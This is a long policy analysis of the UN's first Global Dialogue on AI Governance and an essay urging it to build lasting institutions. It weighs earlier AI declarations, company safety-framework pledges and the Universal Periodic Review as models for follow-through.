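# The June 2026 Call for the UN's First AI Governance Dialogue to Build Institutions Instead of Issuing Another Declaration

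## What was the UN Dialogue in Geneva, and what was it allowed to decide?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries should govern artificial intelligence. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states may take part, whereas the G7, the OECD and the other bodies that did much of the earlier international work on AI rules each cover a small group of states. The Dialogue cannot regulate anyone, and nothing it produces binds a government.

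On 29 June, a week before the session, the website Tech Policy Press published *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, an essay by three staff members of AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental organisation (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026). They argued that the meeting should set up lasting institutions and that words would not be enough. They don't formally define their terms, but their usage is fairly clear. A declaration is a statement of shared principles that creates no body, duty, budget or review. Architecture means standing arrangements that carry principles out: continuing lines of work between the yearly meetings, people responsible for each one, regular reporting, a formal way for evidence to reach the discussion, and resources. The Global Majority means the countries and peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, who make up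 most of humanity. UN officials tend to write "Global South" for roughly the same countries.

### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, proposed the global dialogue. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the group's final report in 2024 recommended both a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all countries. Member states took up both ideas that September in the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation attached to the broader Pact for the Future. They committed to creating the panel and starting the dialogue "in the margins" of existing UN conferences. They left nearly everything else open, including how long the meeting would last and what it would produce, and asked the President of the General Assembly to pick two countries to lead talks on the terms.

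The President picked Costa Rica and Spain, and the talks began in January 2025. Not until the third draft, of 24 June 2025, did the text make clear that it covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 79/325, without a vote. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, although its delegate called for one on an unrelated text at the same meeting. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had kept its main priorities. One of these was capacity-building, which means giving a country the trained people, tools and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. Denmark's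 delegate, speaking for the European Union, emphasized the independence of the scientists and the inclusion of participants from outside government.

The President of the Assembly formally launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, at a three-hour meeting in New York. According to the UN's concept note for the meeting (UN, 2025), the main reason for a forum open to everyone was that 118 countries had no part in any of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates at the launch that the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations. The President then appointed Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, and Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, as Co-Chairs for 2026.

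Regional, thematic and online consultations began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The ITU (International Telecommunication Union) is the UN agency for digital technologies and helped to run the session. More than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue after July. This is weak evidence of what governments in general wanted, because people who write to a UN consultation are likely to favour more of it.

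### The rules in resolution 79/325

Paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) opens the Dialogue to governments "and all relevant stakeholders", a UN phrase for companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. The Dialogue's purpose is to discuss international cooperation and share practices and lessons, and the paragraph does not mention making rules.

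The ITU described the result as an equal seat for every government, and formally no state has a privileged place in the Dialogue. But the Assembly chose Geneva and New York as alternating venues, and Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that this could create financial, travel and visa barriers. The Assembly relied on voluntary contributions from states and companies to fund travel support, on condition that the UN publishes them. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, rates the process only "partly open" to people outside government.

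The Dialogue may last up to two days a year and is held alongside another UN event. In 2026 this was the AI for Good Global Summit, the ITU's AI conference. The Assembly also prescribed the main components: a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. It created no new budget, and in paragraph 10 it asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources and mandates". The ITU, UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's own office share the work.

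Military AI is excluded from the activities of both the Dialogue and the Panel, although the exclusion appears in the preamble rather than the numbered paragraphs. Chatham House asked what this would mean for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. A hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model, and the Assembly gave no test for distinguishing civilian from military uses.

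The mandate is wide within civilian AI. Paragraph 4 lists seven themes, (a) to (g), after the word "including", so the list is open-ended. None of the seven names catastrophic risk. The closest is 4(a), on safe, secure and trustworthy systems. For Geneva, López and Tammsaar grouped the themes into four clusters and chose a government minister and someone from outside government to co-lead each. They announced the names on 8 June in the UN's *Co-chairs' letter* (2026).

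| Cluster | Themes from paragraph 4 | Co-leads' country and organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Gabon; Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models | Trinidad and Tobago; DiploFoundation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems; (d) interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches | Costa Rica; Partnership on AI |
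| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | (e) human rights in the field of AI; (f) transparency, accountability and robust human oversight | Spain; Lawyers Hub Africa |

"Interoperability" in theme (d) means that countries' rules should work together, so that a company that meets one country's requirements does not have to start again in the next. The Co-Chairs kept the cluster names close to the resolution's wording. In the UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the safety cluster had the subtitle "responsible and interoperable approaches". By June the Co-Chairs had replaced it with the Assembly's phrase, "interoperability and compatibility".

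Almost 200 people and organisations submitted 366 expressions of interest in the co-lead posts. Co-leads were to help finish the programme, open their session and help record its main points, along with any "possible follow-up considerations". The Co-Chairs' letter listed no duties for them after the meeting.

The draft programme gave each of the four clusters two hours and ran two at the same time each day, so a delegate who came alone could follow at most two. Governments had two and a half hours in the main hall for formal statements. Much of the remaining time went to plenary exchanges, including one about "the way forward" on the second afternoon.

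### The Scientific Panel

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 19 women and 21 men and submitted their names to the General Assembly.

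The agreement of August 2025 broke down at this step. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the expert Russia had nominated. The American delegate also objected to the Panel and the Dialogue themselves, calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's report of the meeting. So five months before Geneva, the home country of many leading AI companies was on record as opposing the forum in this form.

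The members held their first meeting on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, of Canada, is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field. Ressa, of the Philippines, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Panel's main task is to write an annual report synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly wanted this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists may present evidence relevant to a policy but may not tell governments which policy to adopt. They present the report at the Dialogue so that every delegation, including those without their own AI experts, starts from the same material. UN staff support the Panel but have no right to review or approve its findings.

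The Panel had less than four months between its first meeting and its deadline for Geneva. On 1 July it released a Preliminary Report, in which it warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### What could come out of it

The first session was to end in a Co-Chairs' Summary. Under paragraph 7 of the resolution, the two Co-Chairs identify the Dialogue's main topics and draft the summary. States neither negotiate the wording nor have to agree with it. Global Partners Digital concluded that this reduces the document's political weight, which seems right, because a government can ignore a summary without going back on anything it has signed. The advantage is that the Co-Chairs, writing in their own name, can include a proposal and report that several delegations supported it, even though one determined objector could often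 have it removed from a text that needs everyone's consent.

The resolution gives the Dialogue no procedure for voting, adopting a declaration, spending money or creating subsidiary groups. Paragraph 1 authorises the Panel "to establish working groups as needed", but the Dialogue has no equivalent clause. The Assembly did not prohibit such groups either. The Co-Chairs controlled the topics and the drafting, so they could propose follow-up work but not order it.

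Shortly before the launch, Chatham House judged the new arrangements "mostly powerless" but also the world's most inclusive forum on AI. It saw a realistic hope for new norms, which can influence governments without binding them.

States negotiate in the second cycle. Under paragraph 8, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. They must take account of the earlier summary and of contributions from other stakeholders. Whatever the governments agree goes to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. States did not set a month for the review, and the session runs into 2028. The UN expects the review in 2027, while Chatham House listed the new bodies' assessment for 2028.

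The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The President of the Assembly appointed its Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, on 16 October 2026. After the Dialogue, they will have about four months before the review session opens.

At the review, the Assembly may also decide under paragraph 12 whether the terms of reference of the Dialogue and the Panel continue. The resolution provides for the Dialogue to meet every year but names host events only for 2026 and 2027.

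## What does the essay argue, and is its complaint about declarations fair?

AI Safety Asia, which employs all three authors, has operated since 2024. It holds meetings, publishes research and trains people. By its own count, it has "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries (AI Safety Asia, 2026), though that could mean anything from taking a long course to attending a conference. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) wrote *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They said that debates on AI safety often underrepresent voices from Southeast Asia. Chua and Tham both worked at AI Safety Asia, so the essay's theme was not new to the organization.

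Bąk, the head of policy, lives in Bangkok and previously worked for the UN, the US aid agency and Facebook, according to Tech Policy Press' *Michael L. Bąk*. Sarin co-founded the organisation and leads its research. He grew up in Cambodia after the genocide and later worked at Google, partly on technology for 35 languages with few digital resources. Tech Policy Press' *Supheakmungkol Sarin* also lists him as an AI expert to the members of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the Dialogue. Mak is a lawyer who works on data governance and international disputes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Adrian Mak*.

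The authors have some stake in the answer. One of them advised the body that recommended this forum, and their employer provides the capacity-building that they want governments to treat as a foundation. On Manifund, a website where charities raise money, AI Safety Asia presented the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 as a chance to "move beyond high-level principles". This is a reason to test the argument on evidence from other people, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

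In March, AI Safety Asia had described the problem differently. Writing about how governments should handle an AI crisis that crosses borders, it located the gap "not [in] diplomatic architecture in principle, but operational channels" between the people who test AI systems in different countries. It wanted a regulator in one capital to be able to phone a counterpart in another and compare findings before a crisis grew. In June, three of its staff asked for architecture. The two positions are compatible if the architecture includes such channels, but a UN workstream that only drafts reports would satisfy the essay's wording and leave the problem described in March unsolved.

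### The argument

The essay is a short opinion piece, and its premises are scattered through it. Put in order, they are roughly these:

- Many countries in Asia and the Pacific are receiving AI systems before they have the regulators, technical tools and civic groups to evaluate or challenge them. A few wealthy countries, powerful companies and well-funded research centres shape the rules.
- No forum outside the UN seats all countries as equals and also lets affected communities and technical experts press their case.
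- Governments find it easy to agree that AI should benefit humanity. The agreement changes little, because each country then interprets the words alone.
- Therefore people should judge the Dialogue by what participants build afterwards, who builds it, and for whom.

The essay contains no figures for the shortage of regulators, though people with less of a stake describe a similar problem. At a session in New Delhi in February, Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital and AI, said that countries of the Global South often become passive recipients of AI systems that others developed under different conditions, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Bąk and colleagues add that richer countries have a reason to care, because if a regulator in one country cannot evaluate a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose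 models of its time), a harm may begin there unnoticed. They call this a problem of detection, response and remedy "for everyone".

The claim about the equal seat is formally correct, and equal membership is a good reason for governments to accept a decision as fair. But it doesn't give a forum staff, money or the power to create anything, and the General Assembly had given the Dialogue none of these. Even if the UN is the fairest forum, it follows that the Dialogue should build institutions only if a forum like this can build them or get someone else to. The essay doesn't argue that it can, and I think that is its weakest point.

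The essay also passes over a rival route in its authors' own region. Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Watch reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi session that discussion of AI risks has to outlast the governments now in office and that countries need the means to enforce standards, which otherwise stay "strong on paper". His diagnosis is close to the essay's, and he was applying it through a regional body. Such a body can't represent Africa or Latin America, and the authors could reasonably answer that it doesn't include the countries with the largest AI companies either.

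The remaining premise, that agreement on principles is easy and changes little, is a claim about the past, so it can be checked once it is clear what the authors want instead of agreement.

### Seven tests

Bąk and colleagues make their demands in running prose under four broad points. They can be restated as seven tests:

1. The session closes with a limited and prioritised set of workstreams, meaning lines of work that continue between the yearly meetings.
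2. Each workstream has a named steward, a government, body or person answerable for it, and the stewards come from a balanced mix of regions.
3. There is a clear reporting cycle, so that people can see what is working, where implementation is failing and who needs support.
4. Stakeholders have a formal route for getting evidence into the deliberations.
5. Governments treat capacity-building as the foundation of AI governance and not as a secondary development concern.
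6. The knowledge of affected groups visibly shapes the conclusions. Reviewers check for this, and do not stop at whether somebody consulted the groups.
7. A standing mechanism deals with catastrophic and frontier risks. It has a dedicated workstream with regionally balanced members, a mandate to commission independent technical assessments, and a formal process through which Global Majority governments and researchers help to write the risk frameworks.

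The authors set a deadline only for tests 1 to 4, which a successful first session should have met by its close. These are also the easiest to score, since a reader can check the outcome documents for a list of workstreams and a list of names. Test 5 is harder to score because almost every UN meeting calls capacity-building important, so money and staff would be better evidence. Test 6 requires somebody to trace a particular finding from, say, a group of gig workers into the final text.

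The essay says very little about how any of this would work. It suggests that the Universal Periodic Review, the UN procedure in which states take turns reviewing each other's human rights records, "could provide some inspiration". It says that shared values require resources, but gives no cost and names no funder. It also doesn't say which UN body would host the workstreams, or whether governments, companies or the stewards themselves would have to submit reports under the reporting cycle.

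They also propose no decision rule, and Resolution 79/325 doesn't settle whether a workstream on catastrophic risk would go ahead if one large state objected. The funding gap is just as awkward, because the Assembly added no new budget. An independent assessment of a frontier model costs money and usually needs the cooperation of the company that owns the model. An opinion piece needn't include a budget, but governments would be most likely to disagree on these points, and an essay in favour of architecture could have taken a position on at least one or two of them.

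The word "limited" is also somewhat at odds with what follows it. The authors list eight kinds of people and groups that need training or support, from judges to incident responders. They add six kinds of infrastructure, including policy observatories, audit pipelines and systems for mapping harms, and eight groups of people whose knowledge governance needs. The only workstream they name is on catastrophic risk, which they introduce last and describe in the most detail. They never say what the Dialogue should leave out, and a list of priorities isn't very useful without that.

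On a charitable reading, capacity and local knowledge could be standards for every workstream rather than subjects that need their own. The Dialogue might then run three or four workstreams, including one on catastrophic risk. That would remove part of the problem, but judges, auditors and parliamentarians would still compete for the same trainers and money, so somebody would have to choose among them.

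### What followed the earlier statements

The authors never name a declaration that failed. There were plenty to choose from by June 2026, and what followed them was very uneven.

The nearest precedent was a meeting in the same city, Geneva, a year earlier. The ITU and 53 other UN bodies held it on 10 July 2025, during the AI for Good summit, and called it the AI Governance Dialogue. Despite the name, it was separate from the UN Dialogue, which the General Assembly had not yet created. The meeting's co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, summarised it in ten points, the "Ten Pillars". Their opening point was that AI governance should "move beyond high-level declarations to practical implementation" (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*).

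Nine more points followed, on subjects such as transparency, standards, energy use and the governance of computing power. Al Mesmar and Bouverot gave no organisation a task and set no budget, deadline or review, so a year later there were no commitments to check. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 less than seven weeks after the meeting, but governments had been negotiating that text since January, so it can't be credited to the pillars. The essay's complaint is entirely fair in this case.

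Most recently, in February 2026, governments at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopted a declaration with seven headings, which they called "chakras". Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 endorsements, including those of the United States, China, the EU and the UK. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), later gave the total as 91 countries and international organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the contents as voluntary principles. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research group at the Atlantic Council, makes almost the same criticism as the essay, that the signatories set out principles with no accountability mechanisms or means of enforcement. DFRLab wanted the UN Dialogue to supply both.

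Companies made two specific promises at New Delhi, in a document separate from the declaration. They would publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and they would evaluate their models in more languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the language promise the first of its kind, though nonbinding, and credited it to years of research and advocacy. The summit also produced plans for a Trusted AI Commons, to which the OECD said it would contribute. Less than a year has passed since the summit, so it would be too early to dismiss its results.

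*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that China signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 after staying out of the government declaration in Seoul the year before. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A year later all three endorsed the New Delhi text. Agreement among the leading powers had widened, but their obligations had not grown with it. This fits the essay's remark that such statements are "nearly impossible to disagree with", although two governments did refuse in Paris. The Paris signatories took on no binding duty, and the summits continued in India, with Switzerland to follow in 2027.

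The complaint is much less fair to the Bletchley summit, which the British government hosted in November 2023. Countries there agreed to support Yoshua Bengio in leading a report on the science of AI safety, and several companies agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Bengio's team had an interim version ready in May 2024, and the current edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). AI Safety Asia itself co-hosted a launch reception for that edition in New Delhi, four months before the essay appeared.

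A recurring report with a named chair is architecture in the essay's sense, but the wording of the Bletchley declaration probably did little to bring it about. Ministers and executives were in one place, with the press watching, and they made practical agreements alongside the text. The company promises in New Delhi came about the same way. This is a modest argument for declarations, because they give governments a reason to hold meetings where people agree to act.

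### The Seoul promises

Outsiders have counted how many companies kept the commitments they made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how a company will test its models for severe risks, what level of risk it would find intolerable and what it would do if it reached that level. Four more joined later. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text.

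By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing of the kind: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

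A 60% delivery rate is respectable for a voluntary promise, but it overstates the Seoul summit's effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the summit, and the drafters took inspiration from them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. So the summit prompted at most nine of the twelve companies to publish frameworks, and a few of those nine might have published anyway.

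The frameworks fall short of the pledge. Every signatory had pledged to stop both development and deployment if it couldn't reduce the risk, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

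I wouldn't rely heavily on the raw scores. They compare the companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, and the researchers scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Two other findings by Stelling and colleagues seem more important here. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the crucial points, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its word. The essay's complaint that countries interpret vague language alone applies to these companies too.

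On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the highest score, released a new version of its framework that dropped the strongest of these promises, a commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the older version already had an escape clause and that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. Anthropic also added regular public risk reports. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, though they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse. Still, Anthropic had abandoned a pledge very like the one in Seoul less than two years after the summit.

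Even so, the frameworks had gained some legal force by then. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what legally counts as a violation. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Williams and Freund also cite New York's RAISE Act. Bengio had said in Seoul that formal regulation would eventually have to back up the promises, as Computer Weekly reported at the time, and legislators did supply some. The voluntary frameworks gave them an existing type of document to make compulsory, which is a lot easier than inventing one.

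### Two statements that led to institutions

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is the best counter-example to the essay. The seven governments agreed it in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop advanced AI. In March 2024 they asked the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor who was applying it. The Geneva co-chairs of 2025 never gave a particular body that kind of task. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the request and the trial that followed. The OECD opened a reporting system on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer standard questions about how they manage risk, and anyone can read the answers.

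The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By the end of the year there were 25, from nine countries, and the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version aimed partly at small firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). By late November the OECD's public list held 35 new reports, and at least 15 of the original 25 organisations had reported a second time, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

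That amounts to a working reporting cycle, which is test 3, and it grew out of a text with no legal force. It also shows how far a cycle can run and still fall short of what the essay's authors want:

- **Delivery.** Of the 55 or so organisations that the OECD named in May as having pledged a report, only about 20 were on the list by late November. Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those missing. Submissions are open all year, so some may simply be late.
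- **Verification.** The OECD does not review, screen or verify the reports. Each organisation describes itself.
- **Membership.** The 35 new reports again came from nine countries, and India was the only developing country among them. Nobody reported from Africa, Latin America or China.

The last of these is a point in the essay's favour. The G7 and the OECD moved quickly because they are small groups with a permanent staff, and the result covers the kinds of countries that belong to such groups. If the standard includes "by whom and for whom", the Hiroshima process succeeds in building something but does badly on the rest.

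The Global Digital Compact is an even more awkward example for the essay, because the Dialogue came out of it. The Compact is mostly principles, but both bodies that governments promised in it existed within two years. Someone who dismissed it in September 2024 as one more UN statement would have failed to foresee the forum that the authors now want to improve.

They could reply that the Compact was never just a declaration, because it promised to create two bodies. That reply is consistent with how they use the word. But if every text with consequences counts as architecture, then "declarations change nothing" is true by definition and doesn't help a diplomat decide which texts to avoid.

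A more useful distinction is whether the people who agree a text also give someone a next step that others can check. The G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code. The countries at Bletchley backed Bengio to lead a report. The companies in Seoul promised a document, and others can check whether it exists. The Ten Pillars had no such step, and nothing visible came of them. These are only a few cases, and the texts differ in other ways too, above all in how much their backers wanted to act. I still think the pattern is probably real, because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a commitment that assigns no one a task.

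The word "another" in the essay's title also makes its claim narrower and easier to defend. By 2026 governments had the OECD's 2019 AI principles, to which 50 countries now adhere, as well as the Compact and the texts from four AI summits. Another list of shared values would have added very little to what they had already signed. The early statements at least established that governments were willing to discuss AI together, but later statements don't need to establish that again.

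The title is also slightly inaccurate, since the Geneva session was due to end in a Co-Chairs' Summary, not a declaration. Such a summary can easily turn into something like the Ten Pillars, which two co-chairs had also written in their own name. The warning may apply more directly to the "common understandings" that governments are supposed to negotiate in the second cycle. States that disagree about a great deal will have to consent to that text, and the easiest way to get their consent is to leave out the next steps.

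## Could the follow-through the essay asks for be built, and would it work?

The essay's first four tests describe a routine that would continue between the yearly meetings. Each part of the routine guards against a familiar way that UN processes fail to produce results.

A short list of workstreams helps keep the agenda focused. The seven themes in resolution 79/325 cover most of civilian AI policy, and governments that spend two days on all of it will mostly give speeches. At a meeting in New York in February 2026, diplomats and UN officials had already agreed that the agenda "must be selective and phased", according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Narrow subjects also make workstreams easier to finish. A workstream on "AI and public services" could continue indefinitely, but one that had to write a list of questions for governments to ask before they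 buy welfare software could finish in a year.

New Co-Chairs take over for each Dialogue, so a proposal made one July may have nobody responsible for it by the autumn. Stewards guard against this, but each needs some staff time and a set date to report publicly on the work. Choosing a balanced group of stewards can make responsibility less clear, because when eight governments share a job, each can leave it to the others. Two stewards per workstream, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, would be a reasonable compromise. The General Assembly already uses that formula for the Co-Chairs.

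Reporting helps keep commitments from being forgotten. Bąk and colleagues don't specify who would report, but the effort required depends heavily on that choice. A steward can write up a year's work in ten pages, whereas country reports need a system to collect, check and discuss them.

A formal route for evidence guards against consultation that has no effect. For this to work, someone independent has to summarise the submissions, and someone else has to explain publicly what they did in response. An open call alone isn't enough, because officials can acknowledge submissions without acting on them.

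The people running the Dialogue were already familiar with these ideas. At the February meeting the Co-Chairs promised a roadmap with milestones, roles and expected outputs, as the United Nations Foundation recorded. Participants also warned against "mandate drift" and against duplicating other forums. Jihoon Cha, one of the meeting's hosts, will co-chair the 2027 session.

### How the Universal Periodic Review works

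The Universal Periodic Review is a sensible place for the essay to look for a model, because it is the UN's most ambitious attempt to get every member state to answer questions from the others. The basic rules come from the UN Human Rights Council's *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007), and a review has four steps:

1. **Documents.** The state writes a report of up to 20 pages. The UN human rights office compiles what UN bodies have said about the country, in up to 10 pages. The same office summarises submissions from NGOs and other outsiders, also in up to 10 pages, so the government can't edit its critics.
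2. **Questions.** Other states may send written questions ten working days ahead, according to UPR Info, a Geneva NGO that supports the process. Three countries drawn by lot, the "troika", pass these on. The state then sends a delegation to a session of three and a half hours, where any UN member may question it and make recommendations. NGOs may watch but not speak.
3. **Answers.** The state marks each recommendation as "supported" or "noted". Noting is a polite refusal, but the recommendation stays on the record. The Human Rights Council then adopts the outcome in a meeting where NGOs may comment.
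4. **Follow-up.** The state has about four and a half years to act before its next review, which is supposed to look at what happened to the previous recommendations.

Progress reports halfway through each review cycle are voluntary. Over the three completed cycles, 89 states filed at least one, but only 26 filed one in every cycle, according to Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026).

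The procedure does well on the essay's tests of reporting and evidence, and one government is clearly responsible for each set of answers. It does badly on focus. The average state received 111 recommendations in the first cycle and 210 in the third, spread over 68 themes, and nobody has the job of picking the ten that matter most.

The evidence route is also weaker in practice than on paper. Governments are supposed to consult widely before they write their own reports. The UK, which helped design the review and has funded it, told the UN that it had consulted civil society "at an early stage". But Lane found that two Northern Irish organisations still hadn't heard from the government when they filed their own submissions, five months before the review.

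### Do governments carry out the recommendations?

The largest study is UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014). Its researchers asked governments, NGOs, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had happened to 20,452 recommendations to 165 countries, about two and a half years after each country's first review. They received comments on 11,527 and used them to class 18% as fully carried out, 30% as partly carried out and 48% as not carried out. They could not judge the remaining 4%.

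Governments had done something about 48% of the recommendations that anyone commented on. If they ignored all the others, the share of all recommendations would be 27%. But the 48% may also be too low, because most of the comments came from NGOs, which tend to be critical, and governments still had two years left to act.

Lane compares this with a study of 74 countries by the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, which put the share at 68%. Its researchers relied on what governments reported at their second review, about four years after the first. The extra time explains some of the gap, and governments' more flattering reports about themselves probably explain more. Lane found no comparable study of many countries for any later cycle, so the best figures cover promises made between 2008 and 2011.

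The type of recommendation mattered a great deal. Edward McMahon, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, devised a scale that sorts recommendations by how much action their verb calls for. The table combines first-cycle acceptance rates from Lane with UPR Info's results. It omits a category, mostly advice to seek or share help, that made up 1% of UPR Info's sample.

| What the recommendation asks for | Accepted | Fully or partly carried out after 2.5 years |
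| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue something | 95% | 64% |
| Consider something | 60% | 47% |
| Take general action | 82% | 52% |
| Take a specific action | 56% | 35% |

Vague advice is easy to accept and easy to claim as fulfilled, since almost any effort counts as "further steps". The 35% is therefore probably more meaningful than the 52%. The Dialogue could have the same problem, because stewards who want a good completion rate will be tempted to set vague goals.

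Even full compliance doesn't show that the review caused it. As Lane points out, a government may accept a recommendation because it already planned to act. Sierra Leone, one of UPR Info's success stories, ratified two child labour conventions in the month after other states raised the subject in May 2011. Ratification usually takes longer than that, so the work was probably well under way by then.

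Researchers have tried to measure outcomes directly in two recent studies. Dietrich, Hug and Pauselli (2025), in *Conflict-related sexual violence and the Universal Periodic Review*, examined whether government forces committed less sexual violence after their country received recommendations about it. They used three measures, based on reports by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. Some of their estimates showed a reduction, but most did not. The paper is preliminary and tests a very hard case, since armies at war are unlikely to change their conduct because of a review session in Geneva.

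The other study is more encouraging. *Universal Periodic Review recommendations and trajectories of maternal health*, a preprint from June 2026, covers 89 countries where many women died in childbirth. Each additional recommendation on maternal health was associated with a 0.24% faster yearly fall in the death rate, after adjustment for national income and past instability. The average country received between four and five such recommendations over three cycles. The association is small, and the study's design can't show that the recommendations caused the faster fall. Countries with the worst death rates received the most recommendations, and they may also have received more aid.

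The results also varied with the subject. In UPR Info's data, governments acted on 78% of recommendations about HIV and AIDS, but they failed to act on 90% of those about freedom of movement. Both samples were small (78 and 51 recommendations), but the contrast makes sense because most governments want fewer people to die of AIDS and UN agencies will help them, while governments that restrict movement usually do so deliberately.

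This suggests that peer review helps governments that are willing but short of money or skills, and does little to change unwilling ones. Some AI problems are more like HIV in this respect. For example, a ministry that bought a bad fraud detector has its own reasons to want a better one. But peer review would probably do little to stop a government from using AI to watch its opponents.

### Friendly reviewers and empty chairs

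States also use the review strategically and treat allies differently, as the political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten showed in a 2018 study that Dietrich and colleagues cite. An AI review would add a commercial reason to be lenient with allies. A government whose companies sell welfare software abroad might not want to ask the governments that buy it how well it works.

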